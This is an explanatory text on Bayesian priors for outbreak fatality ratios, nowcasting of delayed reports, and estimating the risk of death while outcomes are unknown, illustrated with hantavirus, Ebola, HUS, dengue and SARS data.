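The probability of d deaths among n patients is proportional to p^d × (1 − p)^(n − d). Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, so the exponents add:

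p^(a + d − 1) × (1 − p)^(b + n − d − 1)

The result is another beta distribution, with parameters a + d and b + n − d. In effect, the forecaster starts with a imaginary deaths and b imaginary survivors, and then adds the real ones. The average of the posterior is

(a + d)/(a + b + n)

This estimate is a weighted average of the base rate, a/(a + b), and the observed ratio, d/n. The weight on the base rate is (a + b)/(a + b + n), the imaginary patients' share of all patients. Laplace's rule of succession is the case with one imaginary death and one imaginary survivor.

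Chile had reported 848 cases of Andes virus by the end of 2013, with yearly death ratios of 32% to 35%, according to *Person-to-Person Household and Nosocomial Transmission of Andes Hantavirus, Southern Chile, 2011* (Martinez-Valdebenito, Calvo and colleagues, 2014). One third therefore seems a fair base rate.

A weak prior might represent that base rate as six imaginary patients, two of whom died. Adding the ship's three deaths and ten survivors gives 5/19, or 26%, with a 95% interval of 10% to 48%. A strong prior might represent it as 60 imaginary patients, 20 of whom died. Adding the same ship data then gives 23/73, or 32%, with a 95% interval of 21% to 43%.

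The strong prior also makes the estimate steadier. Between 8 and 27 May, while the crude ratio dropped by 15 percentage points, the estimate would have dropped from 36% to 26% with the weak prior but only from 34% to 32% with the strong one. This steadiness helps only if the base rate is right for these patients. If the prior gave all 848 Chilean patients full weight, the interval would be about 30% to 36%, and the outcomes of the 13 people on the ship could not have changed it much.

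### How much a historical record should count

The same problem arose in the first week of the 2026 Ebola outbreak. *Estimation of the size of the Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus* (McCabe, Ebbarnezh and colleagues, 2026) estimates the number of cases from reported deaths, which requires a figure for the fraction of cases that end in death. It uses the two earlier Bundibugyo outbreaks, which had 55 deaths in 169 cases. That gives 33%, with a 95% interval of 26% to 40%, and the paper repeats its calculation with all three values.

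That interval is right for estimating the underlying death ratio among patients like those 169, but it is too narrow for predicting the ratio in a third outbreak. Patients in the same outbreak share a strain, clinics, a level of care and a way of finding cases, so their outcomes tend to resemble each other. The data therefore include only two observations of how death ratios vary from one outbreak to the next.

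A hierarchical model separates the two kinds of variation. Suppose that each outbreak has its own true death ratio, and that these ratios vary around a common mean with standard deviation τ. If outbreak j has n_j patients, its observed ratio differs from the common mean with variance

v_j = τ² + p(1 − p)/n_j

where p is roughly the overall ratio. The variance of the forecast for a new outbreak is then

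τ² + 1/(1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

The first term accounts for the new outbreak having its own ratio, and the other reflects uncertainty about the common mean. More patients in the old outbreaks would shrink only p(1 − p)/n_j, so the variance could not fall below 1.5τ² however many patients each outbreak had.

The table applies this to 42 deaths in 131 cases and 13 deaths in 38, which together make up the 169 cases. The last column gives the number of imaginary patients in a beta prior of the same width.

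| Standard deviation between outbreaks (τ) | 95% range for a third outbreak | Worth in patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26–40% | 169 |
| 5 points | 19–48% | about 41 |
| 10 points | 11–60% | about 12 |
| 15 points | 4–74% | about 5 |

Two outbreaks are too few to show which row is right. BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference, gives fatality ratios of 32% for 2007 and 34% for 2012. Chance alone would usually produce a larger gap, so a standard estimate of τ would be zero. But the 2012 figure covers only laboratory-confirmed cases. CDC's list, which includes probable and suspected cases for both outbreaks, now gives 34 deaths in 62 cases for 2012, or 55%. With that count, the combined record becomes 76 deaths in 193 cases, or 39%, and the same estimate of τ rises from zero to about 15 percentage points.

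The 2007 outbreak also has more than one case fatality ratio. *Clinical Manifestations and Case Management of Ebola Haemorrhagic Fever* gives 37 deaths in 149 cases, or 25%. De Padua and Akhmetzhanov (2026), in *Estimated Transmissibility and Case Fatality Rate of Bundibugyo Virus, Uganda, 2007*, started from 39 deaths in 116 confirmed and probable cases, or 34%. After allowing for missed cases, they estimated that the ratio was 31% before control measures began and 25% afterwards, so the risk of death differed even among patients in the same outbreak.

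When a record is this short, the forecaster has to borrow τ from somewhere else. Since 2003, CDC's list has eight outbreaks of the Zaire species with at least 50 cases, and their death ratios run from 40% to 90%. After subtracting the part that chance would explain, the standard deviation between them is about 16 points. Bundibugyo outbreaks may vary less, but 5 points looks optimistic and zero is hard to defend. A range of roughly 10% to 60% would have been a more honest prior in May 2026 than 26% to 40%. (The crude ratio after 100 days was 48%, as Rossow and colleagues reported, though that figure still needed correcting for patients whose outcome was unknown.)

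The same argument applies to the ship. *Differentiated Contact Tracing for Emerging Zoonotic Hantavirus and Ebolavirus Infections* (Broccolo and Galdiero, 2026) describes two earlier Andes virus outbreaks in Argentina. Nine of 16 cases were fatal at El Bolsón in 1996, and 11 of 34 at Epuyén in 2018. Those ratios, 56% and 32%, imply a standard deviation between outbreaks of about 13 points, though an estimate from two small outbreaks is very rough. If it is about right, no historical record of Andes virus should count for more than about a dozen patients in predicting the next outbreak, however many patients it contains. The weak prior was therefore closer to the right weight than the strong one, and 26% was the better estimate for the cluster.

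### Discounting old data

A forecaster who can't fit a hierarchical model can give the old data less weight directly by using a power prior, which raises the likelihood of those data to a power between 0 and 1. For deaths and survivors, this multiplies both counts by that power. With a power of 0.25, the 55 deaths and 114 survivors from the Bundibugyo outbreaks become 13.75 deaths and 28.5 survivors, and the 95% range widens to 19–47%, nearly the same as in the hierarchical model with τ at 5 points. Reducing the 848 Chilean cases to the weight of a dozen patients would take a power of about 0.014.

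Forecasters have to set the power by judging how far conditions have changed. For Andes virus, they have changed a good deal. Diethelm-Varela, Atero and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological and Individual-Level Factors Associated With Hantavirus Cardiopulmonary Syndrome Notifications*, found 91 deaths among 462 patients in Chilean hospitals between 2010 and 2020, or 20%. Part of the difference from the older 33% may be that hospital data leave out people who died before admission. *Cardiopulmonary Failure in Hantavirus Disease* attributes the apparent decline in hantavirus deaths to better detection of mild cases and wider access to machines that take over the work of the heart and lungs, not to any change in the virus.

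The low death ratio in Uganda's Bundibugyo virus outbreak was similarly ambiguous. According to *Ebola Hemorrhagic Fever Associated with Novel Virus Strain, Uganda, 2007–2008*, it could mean that the strain was less virulent or that patients were found sooner and treated better. Of the two, only lower virulence would be a reason to expect a low ratio again in 2026, because the better care would have been specific to one Ugandan district.

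A power prior discounts the old data by the same amount whether or not they fit the new data, while a robust mixture prior discounts them more when the fit is poor. The forecaster gives most of the probability to an informative prior based on the old data and the rest to a vague one. Bayes' rule then shifts probability towards whichever prior predicted the new data better.

Suppose the mixture puts 80% of its weight on the strong prior for Andes virus (20 imaginary deaths in 60 patients) and 20% on a flat prior, under which every death ratio is equally plausible. Three deaths in 13 patients had a probability of 18% under the strong prior and 7% under the flat prior. The likelihood ratio is 2.5, so the odds on the strong prior rise from 4:1 to 10:1, and the combined estimate of the death ratio is 31%. If ten of the 13 patients had died instead, that result would have had a probability of only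 0.3% under the strong prior. The strong prior's weight would have dropped to 15%, and the combined estimate would have been 68%. The strong prior alone would have given 41%.

### Checking whether prior and data conflict

Forecasters should check for such a conflict before combining the prior with the data. They can do this by calculating the probability, under the prior alone, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, allowing for both uncertainty in the death ratio and chance variation among patients. For the strong Andes prior, the probability of three or fewer deaths in 13 patients is 34%, so there is no sign of conflict.

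A forecaster who had relied on El Bolsón alone would have had more reason to doubt the prior. If the true fatality ratio were exactly 56%, the chance of three or fewer deaths in 13 cases would be 1.6%. But El Bolsón had only 16 patients, so the ratio is uncertain. With a prior of nine deaths and seven survivors, the chance rises to 5.5%, which is low enough to question the prior but not to reject it. A prior given too much weight can therefore seem to conflict with data that would be compatible with a properly uncertain one.

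For Bundibugyo virus, the result of the same check depends heavily on the counting rules. With the 2007 outbreak as the prior, one count of the 2012 outbreak, 13 deaths in 38 cases, is an ordinary result. Another count gives 34 deaths in 62 cases, and the chance of at least that many deaths is about 0.2%. When a check fails that badly, the forecaster should find out why before choosing a compromise between the prior and the new data. The two groups may have had different care or different case definitions, and averaging them would hide the reason for the mismatch. Passing the check means little with only a few observations, since data from 13 patients can reveal only a very large mismatch.

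### What the arithmetic assumes

The beta-binomial update treats each patient as a random draw from the population of interest, with a known outcome. The ship's patients were not a random draw, and two were still in hospital on 2 July, so their outcomes were unknown. If both had died, the crude ratio would have been 38% and the estimate with the weak prior 37%. A later section covers corrections for unknown outcomes.

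The patients on the ship were also unusually old, with a median age of 65. The three who died were 69, 70 and 79. Diethelm-Varela and colleagues' hospital patients were 36 on average, and the older ones were more likely to die. That is a reason to expect a higher ratio on the ship than in the Chilean record.

Differences in detection biased the comparison in the opposite direction. *Andes virus reaches Europe* (Sberna, Pályi and colleagues, 2026) cites antibody surveys of healthy people showing that some infections are mild or cause no symptoms and may go unrecognised. Health authorities in several countries tested and monitored the ship's contacts for weeks, so they probably found mild cases that routine surveillance in rural Chile would have missed. A forecaster can adjust for either difference, but not by adding imaginary patients, because adding them only increases confidence in a rate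 for the wrong population.

### The objection that priors are subjective

Two analysts can look at the same 13 patients and report different death ratios because they chose different priors, and critics object to the approach for this reason. Analysts usually respond by repeating the calculation with every prior a reasonable critic might prefer and publishing all the results.

Candidate base rates for the ship include the 20% from Chilean hospitals and the 33% from the older Chilean record. The *Epidemiological alert* (2025) from PAHO, the health agency for the Americas, reports 59 deaths among 229 hantavirus cases in eight countries in 2025, or 26%, though not all of those countries have Andes virus. WHO noted that the fatality ratio can reach 40% to 50%, particularly in older patients, so 45% is a defensible base rate for a ship full of older passengers.

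| Base rate | Estimate, weak prior (6 patients) | Estimate, strong prior (60 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 21% |
| 26% | 24% | 25% |
| 33% | 26% | 32% |
| 45% | 30% | 41% |

With the weak prior, the choice of base rate moves the estimate by eight points, much less than the width of any of the intervals. With the strong prior, it moves the estimate by 20 points, so an analyst who used a strong prior would need to justify it well. No prior in the table supports the view that the disease was harmless or killed most of its patients.

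Sensitivity analysis can also show that the data contain almost no information about a question. Subedi and colleagues estimated the reproduction number on the ship with a prior that allowed any value from 0.5 to 3. The posterior was concentrated near 3, and when they raised the limit to 4, it was concentrated near 4. They rightly concluded that 13 cases were too few to determine the number. They also found that several people were probably already infected when they boarded. That finding held under both priors, so it deserves more trust, but it still depends on the assumption that everyone on board mixed evenly.

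An analyst who leaves out the prior and reports three in 13 is still making judgements. The analyst has decided which cases count and has given the Chilean record a weight of zero, which is at least as debatable as giving it the weight of six patients.

The reply also has a weakness, because it covers only the alternatives the analyst thought of. McCabe and colleagues ran a sensitivity analysis with death ratios of 26%, 33% and 40%, and stated that they were assuming the new outbreak would resemble the old ones. They kept the same three values in the version published in June. But all three came from the same pool of 169 patients, so they tested the effect of sampling error and left out the larger uncertainty about whether a third outbreak would have the same death ratio.

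## Filling in reports that have not yet arrived

Counts for the most recent days are incomplete because some reports have not yet arrived, and no choice of prior can make up for the missing reports. A nowcast estimates what those counts will be once the reports arrive. Insurers worked on the same problem earlier because they must set aside money for accidents that have happened but have not yet led to a claim. In public health, reporting delays range from several days for influenza and Ebola to years for AIDS, according to *Nowcast-It*, which presents software for correcting for them.

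### The reporting triangle

A nowcast needs two dates for each case: the date of the event, such as falling ill or entering hospital, and the date the report arrived. Epidemiologists arrange the counts in a table with a row for each event date and a column for each delay. The recent rows are short, because long delays have not had time to happen, so the filled cells form a triangle. Here is an invented one:

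| Week of illness | Reported the same week | 1 week later | 2 weeks later | 3 weeks later | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 36 | 30 | – | 96 |
| 3 | 40 | 48 | – | – | 88 |
| 4 | 55 | – | – | – | 55 |

The totals suggest an epidemic in decline. But suppose that 25% of reports normally arrive in the same week, 55% by the following week, 80% by the week after that, and all of them by the third. The basic nowcast is

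estimated cases = reports so far / share of reports normally in by now

which gives 100, 120, 160 and 220. The apparent fall is a rise, and cases have more than doubled in three weeks. A forecaster could have seen this without any calculation by reading down the same-week column (25, 30, 40, 55), which compares all four weeks at the same age.

The error in the raw totals also affects anything computed from them. *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* lists incomplete recent counts as a limitation of its real-time method. If an analyst applies that method to the totals above, it will show transmission falling.

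The nowcast becomes less certain as the share of cases reported so far falls. If each of N true cases has independently had a probability q of being reported, the nowcast has a standard deviation of √(N(1 − q)/q). The estimated share may also be wrong, and an error of the same size changes the nowcast more when the share is small.

| Week | Share in | Estimate | 95% range from chance alone | Range if the share is off by 5 points |
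|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 120 | 109–131 | 113–128 |
| 3 | 55% | 160 | 138–182 | 147–176 |
| 4 | 25% | 220 | 170–270 | 183–275 |

The rise between weeks 3 and 4 would disappear if 34% of week 4's reports had come in instead of 25%.

### How long reports take

Pooling all the reports, the obvious way to find the shares, overstates how many arrive without delay. Of the 339 reports in the triangle, 150 (44%) arrived in the same week, but the true share is 25%. Right truncation causes this error, because week 4, the largest week, can only contribute reports with no delay. With the pooled shares, the nowcast would be 100, 102, 113 and 124, and the forecaster would miss most of the rise.

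Growth makes reporting delays look even shorter than they are, and this bias lasts as long as the growth does. In an epidemic growing at rate r, reports that took d days to arrive come from a time when the epidemic was smaller by a factor of e^(−rd), so delays of d days are underrepresented by that factor. If delays follow an exponential distribution with mean m, the reports on file have a mean delay of m/(1 + rm). With a true mean of ten days and an epidemic that doubles every week, the apparent mean is about five days.

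The remedy is to compare report counts at two delays using only weeks old enough to have both. Weeks 1 to 3 had 95 same-week reports and 114 reports a week later, a ratio of 1.2, so week 4 should receive about 55 × 1.2 = 66 more reports next week. Repeating the step for the later columns adds 55 and then 44, for an expected week 4 total of 220. Insurers call this method the chain ladder. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a free software package for health agencies that applies it.

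In the first weeks of an outbreak, hardly any rows are complete, so the delays have to be estimated from other data. In *Learning Survival Models with Right-Censored Reporting Delays*, Shikuri and Fujisawa (2025) propose estimating them in a related group with complete follow-up and transferring the results. This is sensible if both groups have similar delays. When Johnson and colleagues applied national delays to each age group in German COVID-19 hospital data, their error score rose by 14% overall and more than doubled for children under five. Reports on young children arrived faster than average, so the national delays made the estimates for them too high.

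### A Bayesian nowcast, step by step

A Bayesian nowcast gives a probability for every possible total, rather than the single estimate obtained by dividing the reports received so far by the share expected to have arrived. Höhle and an der Heiden developed an influential version in *Bayesian Nowcasting during the STEC O104:H4 Outbreak in Germany, 2011*, using data from an outbreak of a dangerous strain of *E. coli* spread by contaminated sprouts. They estimated how many patients were hospitalised each day with haemolytic-uraemic syndrome (HUS), a severe complication, while reports were still passing from hospitals through local and state health departments to the national institute.

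For each delay d, their model first calculates the cases with a delay of exactly d as a share of all cases with a delay of d or less, using only dates old enough for reports with that delay to have arrived. In the triangle above, the share is 20/100 for three weeks, 55/176 for two weeks and 114/209 for one week. Removing the three-week reports leaves 80% of the total, removing the two-week reports as well leaves 55%, and removing the one-week reports leaves 25%. These are the same shares as the chain ladder's, but the model treats them as uncertain and gives them a prior in the form of imaginary cases, much like the beta prior for a death ratio.

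The day's total number of cases, N, also gets a prior, which is a Poisson distribution whose unknown mean follows a gamma distribution. In the model, each of the N cases has a probability q of having reached the data so far. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each possible N is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the binomial probability of the reports received. Because q is uncertain, the computer draws a plausible set of delays, calculates the probability of every N, repeats this 100 to 1,000 times and averages the results.

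This version treats each day's total as unrelated to the day before, which wastes information when one patient infects the next. McGough, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing*, linked successive weeks. They modelled the number of cases from week t that arrive with delay d as a Poisson count with mean λ(t, d), where

log λ(t, d) = α(t) + log β(d)

Here β(d) is the share of reports with delay d, and α(t) is the logarithm of the expected number of cases in week t. Each α(t) equals the previous week's value plus a random step, and the model estimates the typical size of the steps from the data.

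Suppose the typical step is 0.3, so that cases usually change by about a third or less in a week, and that week 3's estimate of 160 and the delays are certain. The 55 reports for week 4 then give an estimate of about 210, instead of the 220 from simple division. If the same 220 had come from only five reports, with a much smaller share of cases reported so far, the estimate would be about 175, because the model would give more weight to the previous week's level. With no reports, simple division gives zero, but the model still gives a usable estimate.

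*Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (Wilsens, Antonio and Claeskens, 2025) presents an algorithm that fills the empty cells with expected values, refits separate models for the occurrence of cases and for the reporting delays, and repeats both steps. If these models are boosted decision trees or neural networks, the analyst need not specify in advance how weekends, holidays or regions affect reporting. The tree version performed best on Argentine COVID-19 data.

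### How accurate nowcasts have been

Researchers can check nowcasts against the final counts once the missing reports arrive. One test is whether the intervals contain the final count as often as they should, which for 95% intervals is about 95% of the time.

| Data | Method | Intended coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUS, Germany (Höhle and an der Heiden) | Older method with a bell curve for the error | 95% | 84% |
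| HUS, Germany | Bayesian, constant delays | 95% | 95% |
| HUS, Germany | Bayesian, smooth epidemic curve and a change in delays | 95% | 91% |
| Dengue, Puerto Rico (McGough and colleagues) | Bayesian, constant delays | 95% | 90% |
| Dengue, Puerto Rico | Bayesian, linked weeks | 95% | 85% |
| Influenza-like illness, US (McGough and colleagues) | Bayesian, constant delays | 95% | 0% |
| Influenza-like illness, US | Bayesian, linked weeks | 95% | 100% |
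| COVID-19 in hospital, Germany (Johnson and colleagues) | Chain ladder | 95% | 96% |
| Norovirus, England (Johnson and colleagues) | Chain ladder | 90% | 90% |

For influenza-like illness, the typical error was 6% for the constant-delay model and 7% for the model that linked weeks, but none of the constant-delay model's 170 weekly intervals contained the final count. Someone comparing only the point estimates would have chosen the constant-delay model, even though its intervals were useless.

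Dengue was much harder to nowcast, because only about 4% of cases had been reported by the end of the week in which people fell ill, compared with 82% for influenza-like illness. In weeks with at least one early report, the typical error was 46% with linked weeks and 124% without. In the other 45% of weeks, the constant-delay model gave no nowcast. The comparison is a little unfair to Höhle and an der Heiden, whose fuller model also smooths the epidemic curve. McGough and colleagues left that model out because its software requires the date on which delays changed, which forecasters rarely know at the time.

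That fuller model did best over the whole German outbreak. Höhle and an der Heiden made 330 nowcasts, leaving out the latest three days because chance dominated them, and scored each by how far its probabilities lay from the final count. The mean score, where lower is better, was 1.39 for the fuller model and 1.77 for the constant-delay version. But early on, when the numbers were highest, the fuller model was no better than the simpler ones because it extrapolated the curve too far.

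The model that ignored right truncation scored 1.79, almost the same as the model that corrected for it. On 23 May 2011, the authorities had asked local and state offices to pass on suspected HUS cases at once, without the usual quality checks, and delays became shorter. Pooling delays without correcting for truncation makes them look too short, which happened to match the new situation. In simulated data with constant delays, the correction helped at every lag.

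Simple methods have done well in recent comparisons. The chain ladder of Johnson and colleagues sets its intervals by repeating the nowcast for past dates and measuring how far the results were from the counts that later arrived. They tested it on norovirus data from *An application of nowcasting methods*, a study of the winter of 2023/24 in England. They used the weighted interval score, which penalises both wide intervals and final counts that fall outside them. Carrying the previous week's figures forward scored 2.29 times as badly as the chain ladder. A regression model with smooth curves and weekday effects scored 35% better than the chain ladder, and a full Bayesian model scored 11% better.

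Refinements did not carry over from one dataset to another. Estimating delays separately for each weekday improved the score by 7% in the German COVID-19 data but worsened it by 26% to 51% for norovirus, because the estimates required older data and the delays had since changed. Johnson and colleagues also found an error in the code for the simple method from an earlier German comparison. Correcting it improved the score by 9% across age groups, more than any refinement they tried on those data.

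#### Nowcasting variants

Each week, research teams in the US SARS-CoV-2 Variant Nowcast Hub estimate each variant's share of infections in every state, from 31 days in the past to 10 days ahead. MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States*, scored the first season, from October 2024 to June 2025, against the virus sequences available 90 days after each nowcast. They classified late sequences by the variant definitions in force when the teams made their estimates, and scored only days for which no sequences had arrived by then, so that no team could gain by copying early data.

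The baseline for judging the five competing models pooled all US sequences and gave every state the same estimate. Outside California, the best model only matched it, with error scores within 1% of the baseline's. In California, two models from the state health department had point-estimate errors 1% to 2% lower than the baseline's, probably because they used local data that were more plentiful and arrived sooner. Pooling was hard to beat because many states had little data. California collected 9,220 sequences over the season, while Idaho, Maine and Nebraska had one each. MacArthur and colleagues add that the baseline has done less well since that season.

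If reporting delays are the same for all variants, they don't bias a variant's share of sequences, but small numbers can still make it misleading. On 19 February 2025, the sequences available from outside California showed variant 25A jumping from under 25% to 50% in the last week with data. Fuller data later showed a much more gradual rise. Three models gave uncertainty intervals, and in California all three models' intervals contained the final share too rarely while 25A was spreading.

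### Backlogs, strain and missing dates

All of these methods need some regularity in how reports arrive, and the triangle can show when that regularity breaks down. A real surge raises a whole row, because the row contains everyone who fell ill that week. A backlog that a laboratory clears at once raises a diagonal, which contains the reports that arrived in the same week. Faster or slower reporting moves cases between columns.

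Backlogs distort a nowcast most when officials record old cases under the date of the test result, because the cases then look new and the nowcast multiplies them. Thirty such cases in week 4 of the example would add 120 to the estimate. Confirmed Ebola cases in the DRC rose from 125 on 27 May 2026, according to TravelHealthPro, to 321 on 31 May, according to Dawn's *WHO reports sharp drop in suspected Ebola cases from 906 to 116* (2026). That is an average of 49 new confirmations a day, compared with 23 on 1 June. Daily numbers always vary, but such a sharp rise and fall fits the testing backlog that WHO described better than it fits a change in the epidemic.

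A sudden rise in early reports can make a nowcast too high even when every date is right. In one week of August 1998 and another of August 2010, the number of initial dengue reports in Puerto Rico rose by 16 and 17, after usually changing by two or three a week. When only 4% of reports normally arrive that early, 16 extra reports imply 400 extra cases. McGough and colleagues' model greatly overestimated cases in both weeks, then corrected the error a week later.

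Strain on a health system has the opposite effect. If overworked staff report only 15% of week 4's cases on time instead of 25%, the 220 true cases produce 33 reports and a nowcast of 132. The forecaster would announce a decline while the system was becoming overwhelmed. A steady rise in successive nowcasts for the same week is a warning sign of slower reporting. If they keep falling, reporting has probably become faster.

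Forecasters can adapt to changing delays by estimating them only from recent data, but a short window makes the estimates erratic. For dengue, the typical error with a five-week window was more than ten times that with windows of 12 weeks or longer. *Nowcasting for Real-Time COVID-19 Tracking in New York City* reports that a two-week window worked better than a three-week one in spring 2020, when the city had daily data and a median delay of two days. The city's health department kept the two-week window for mpox in 2022 and stopped displaying estimates for weekends, according to *Nowcasting to Monitor Real-Time Mpox Trends During the 2022 Outbreak*.

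Another option is to model changes in the delays. Günther, Bender and colleagues (2020), in *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria*, let the delays vary over time and by weekday. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* reports that modellers worked alongside the teams that processed the data, so they could update the model as processing changed. Such collaboration is probably the best protection, because a statistical model alone can detect a change in delays only after some of the affected reports have arrived.

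Missing event dates cause a less visible error. Of the 827 confirmed HUS cases that Höhle and an der Heiden considered, 169 had no hospitalisation date, although officials had recorded 101 of those patients as hospitalised. A reporting triangle can include only cases with dates, so even a perfect nowcast would have ended up about a fifth below the total. Replacing missing dates with the report date, as the curators of the public Ebola line list do for some deaths, creates false delays of zero and makes reporting look faster than it is.

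### Suspected cases that later disappeared

The methods above also assume that later reports can only add to a count, but the count of suspected Ebola cases in the Democratic Republic of Congo fell in late May 2026. Bernama's *Suspected Ebola Cases Surpass 1,000 In Democratic Republic Of Congo* (2026) reports that the health ministry had counted 1,077 suspected and 121 confirmed cases as of 26 May. By 31 May, there were 116 suspected cases. A forecaster who assumed that 80% of reports had arrived by 26 May would have predicted a final count of about 1,350 suspected cases.

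Much of the fall came from testing, which showed that many people on the list had other diseases. Confirmed cases rose by 200 over the same five days, so confirmations can account for at most about a fifth of the 961 cases that left the list.

The ministry also changed what it was counting. On 29 May, it removed suspected cases that had been ruled out and suspected deaths still under investigation, according to a US CDC statement quoted in Geo News' *WHO says suspected Ebola cases drop to 116 after hundreds ruled out*. The 1,077 was a running total of everyone who had been suspected of having Ebola, while the 116 were mostly people still waiting for a result. The two figures therefore shouldn't be plotted on the same curve, and the difference between them doesn't show whether the outbreak was shrinking.

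A forecaster could still have used the 1,077 by estimating how many of those people would test positive. Laboratories were finding the virus in about 19% of samples in late May, which implies about 205 confirmations. The actual increase by 31 May was 200. The estimate was that close partly by luck, because some of the newly confirmed patients had probably joined the list after 26 May, and some of the 1,077 were still waiting for results. More generally, Johnson and colleagues say that both simple and complex nowcasting methods still need adapting to counts that officials later revise downwards.

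### The low week of October 2026

A nowcast can estimate how many reports are late, but not how many cases will never be reported. Suppose officials eventually record a fraction a of all cases, and a fraction q of those records has arrived so far. The data then contain a × q of the true number, but we can estimate only q from the reporting triangle. If a falls from 40% to 20% because teams lose access to half the affected area, even a perfect nowcast will halve although the epidemic has not changed.

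Late reports and missing reports may both have lowered the count for the week around the start of October, which was 278 confirmed Ebola cases. If only 57% of that week's reports had arrived, the final count would have been about 487, the same as WHO's figure for its latest completed week. A nowcast could have corrected for the late reports. But the loss of access that Africa CDC had warned about affected Katwa, Beni, Butembo, Nizi and Nia-Nia, and patients there whom no team reached would never have appeared in the data.

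Other figures CIDRAP reported at the time gave mixed evidence. Weekly deaths had fallen from a peak of 364 in mid-August to 192, and 18 health zones had gone more than 21 days without a new case, which suggested a real decline. But the ratio of deaths to new cases was 69% (192 to 278), well above the 48% for the whole outbreak. Teams may have been missing living patients, although the ratio also rises in a real decline because deaths come later than cases. New cases were down 32% in Ituri but rising in Tshopo and North Kivu. Since Katwa, Beni and Butembo are in North Kivu, the true rise there may well have been steeper than reported.

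Between 6 October and 2 December, WHO's confirmed total for the DRC grew by 3,822, or about 470 a week, close to the 475 to 487 a week that WHO had reported for completed weeks before the dip. A gap in reporting is therefore a more likely explanation for most of the two-fifths drop than a real fall in infections followed by a return to almost exactly their earlier level.

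## Estimating the risk of death while outcomes are unknown

Late and missing reports also distort the ratio of deaths to cases, which is usually the first available measure of how dangerous an outbreak is. On 2 June 2026, 62 of the 363 people with confirmed Ebola in the DRC had died, according to *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*. That is a crude case fatality ratio (CFR) of 17%. By 2 December, WHO had counted 6,209 deaths in 12,550 cases, or 49.5%. The ratio could have risen without the virus becoming deadlier, because it also depends on how many patients are still ill and which patients get tested.

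These two influences pull in opposite directions, as Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues (2015), in *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks*, explain. Deaths that have not happened yet make the ratio too low, and mild cases that nobody counts make it too high. (Statisticians call the records of patients who are still ill right-censored.)

Suppose a disease kills 10 of every 100 people it infects, and officials find only 50 of the 100, including all 10 who will die. The infection fatality ratio (IFR), the share of all infected people who die, is 10%. The final case fatality ratio (CFR), the share of known patients who die, will be 20%. If four of the ten have died so far, the crude CFR is 8%, which is close to the IFR only because the deaths yet to occur nearly offset the infections officials missed. A forecaster who corrects only for the delay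 in deaths will arrive at 20%, which is correct for known patients but twice the risk to an infected person.

### Two simple ratios

The crude CFR treats every patient who is still ill as a survivor. The obvious alternative leaves those patients out:

deaths / (deaths + recoveries)

*Methods for Estimating the Case Fatality Ratio* (Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues, 2005) compared both ratios using data from Hong Kong's 2003 epidemic of SARS, a severe respiratory disease. The final official count was 302 deaths in 1,755 cases, or 17.2%. In the first week of April, when the epidemic was already declining, 86% of patients still had no known outcome. On 17 April the crude CFR was still only 5.3%, according to *Estimating the case fatality ratio for COVID-19 using a time-shifted distribution analysis*. The ratio rose over the following weeks as patients died, and some observers concluded that the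 virus was evolving to be more lethal.

The second ratio did much better, coming close to the eventual figure on most of the dates Ghani and colleagues checked. On 16 April, however, it was too low, and its 95% interval excluded the eventual value. The ratio works when deaths and recoveries take about equally long, and in Hong Kong both took an average of 23 days from admission. This match was partly luck, because clinical guidelines helped determine how long survivors stayed in hospital.

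With COVID-19, recovery took longer than death on average. *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019* (Verity, Okell and colleagues, 2020) put the mean time from first symptoms at 17.8 days for death and 24.7 days for discharge. With delays of that length and spread, and cases growing by 14% a day as they did early on in China, deaths would have made up 21% of known outcomes if 10% of patients eventually died. *Real-time tentative assessment of the epidemiological characteristics of novel coronavirus infections* used the share of deaths among known outcomes for an early estimate of the risk to hospital patients in Wuhan. With four deaths and 25 recoveries by 21 January 2020, the estimate was 14%, with a 95% interval of 3.9% to 32%. The paper warned that this figure would be too high if deaths continued to be reported but recoveries did not.

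WHO's December figures for Ebola in the DRC include 3,512 recoveries, and deaths make up 64% of known outcomes. The other 2,829 patients have no recorded outcome. At the pace of late November, it would take 45 days to add that many cases, and few people are ill with Ebola for that long. Most of these patients have probably recovered without anyone recording it, so 64% is a clear overestimate of the risk of death. Deaths would make up 72% of all cases if all 2,829 had died, and 49.5% if none had.

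### Using the patients who are still ill

A patient who has spent two weeks in hospital without dying or recovering provides some information, but neither simple ratio uses it. Ghani and colleagues adapted the Kaplan–Meier method, a standard way of estimating survival from incomplete records, to two competing outcomes. For each day since admission, they divided the deaths on that day by the number of patients still in hospital and under observation, and did the same for recoveries. They then combined the daily risks to estimate the overall risk of death.

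In an invented example that uses weeks instead of days, 30 of 100 patients leave the calculation after the first week and 22 after the second, because they were admitted too recently for anyone to know what happened next.

| Week in hospital | Patients observed | Die | Recover | Chance of dying in this week | Chance of recovering in this week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 5 | 5% | 5% |
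| 2 | 60 | 6 | 12 | 0.90 × 10% = 9% | 0.90 × 20% = 18% |
| 3 | 20 | 2 | 10 | 0.63 × 10% = 6.3% | 0.63 × 50% = 31.5% |

The 0.90 and 0.63 are the chances of still being in hospital when the week begins. Adding up the columns gives a 20.3% chance of having died by the end of week 3 and a 54.5% chance of having recovered. The remaining 25.2% is unresolved. If the unresolved patients divide in the same proportions, the estimate is

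0.203 / (0.203 + 0.545) = 27%

The crude CFR in this example is 13%, and the ratio based on known outcomes is 32.5%. Without any assumption about the unresolved patients, we can conclude only that the ratio lies between 20.3% and 45.5%.

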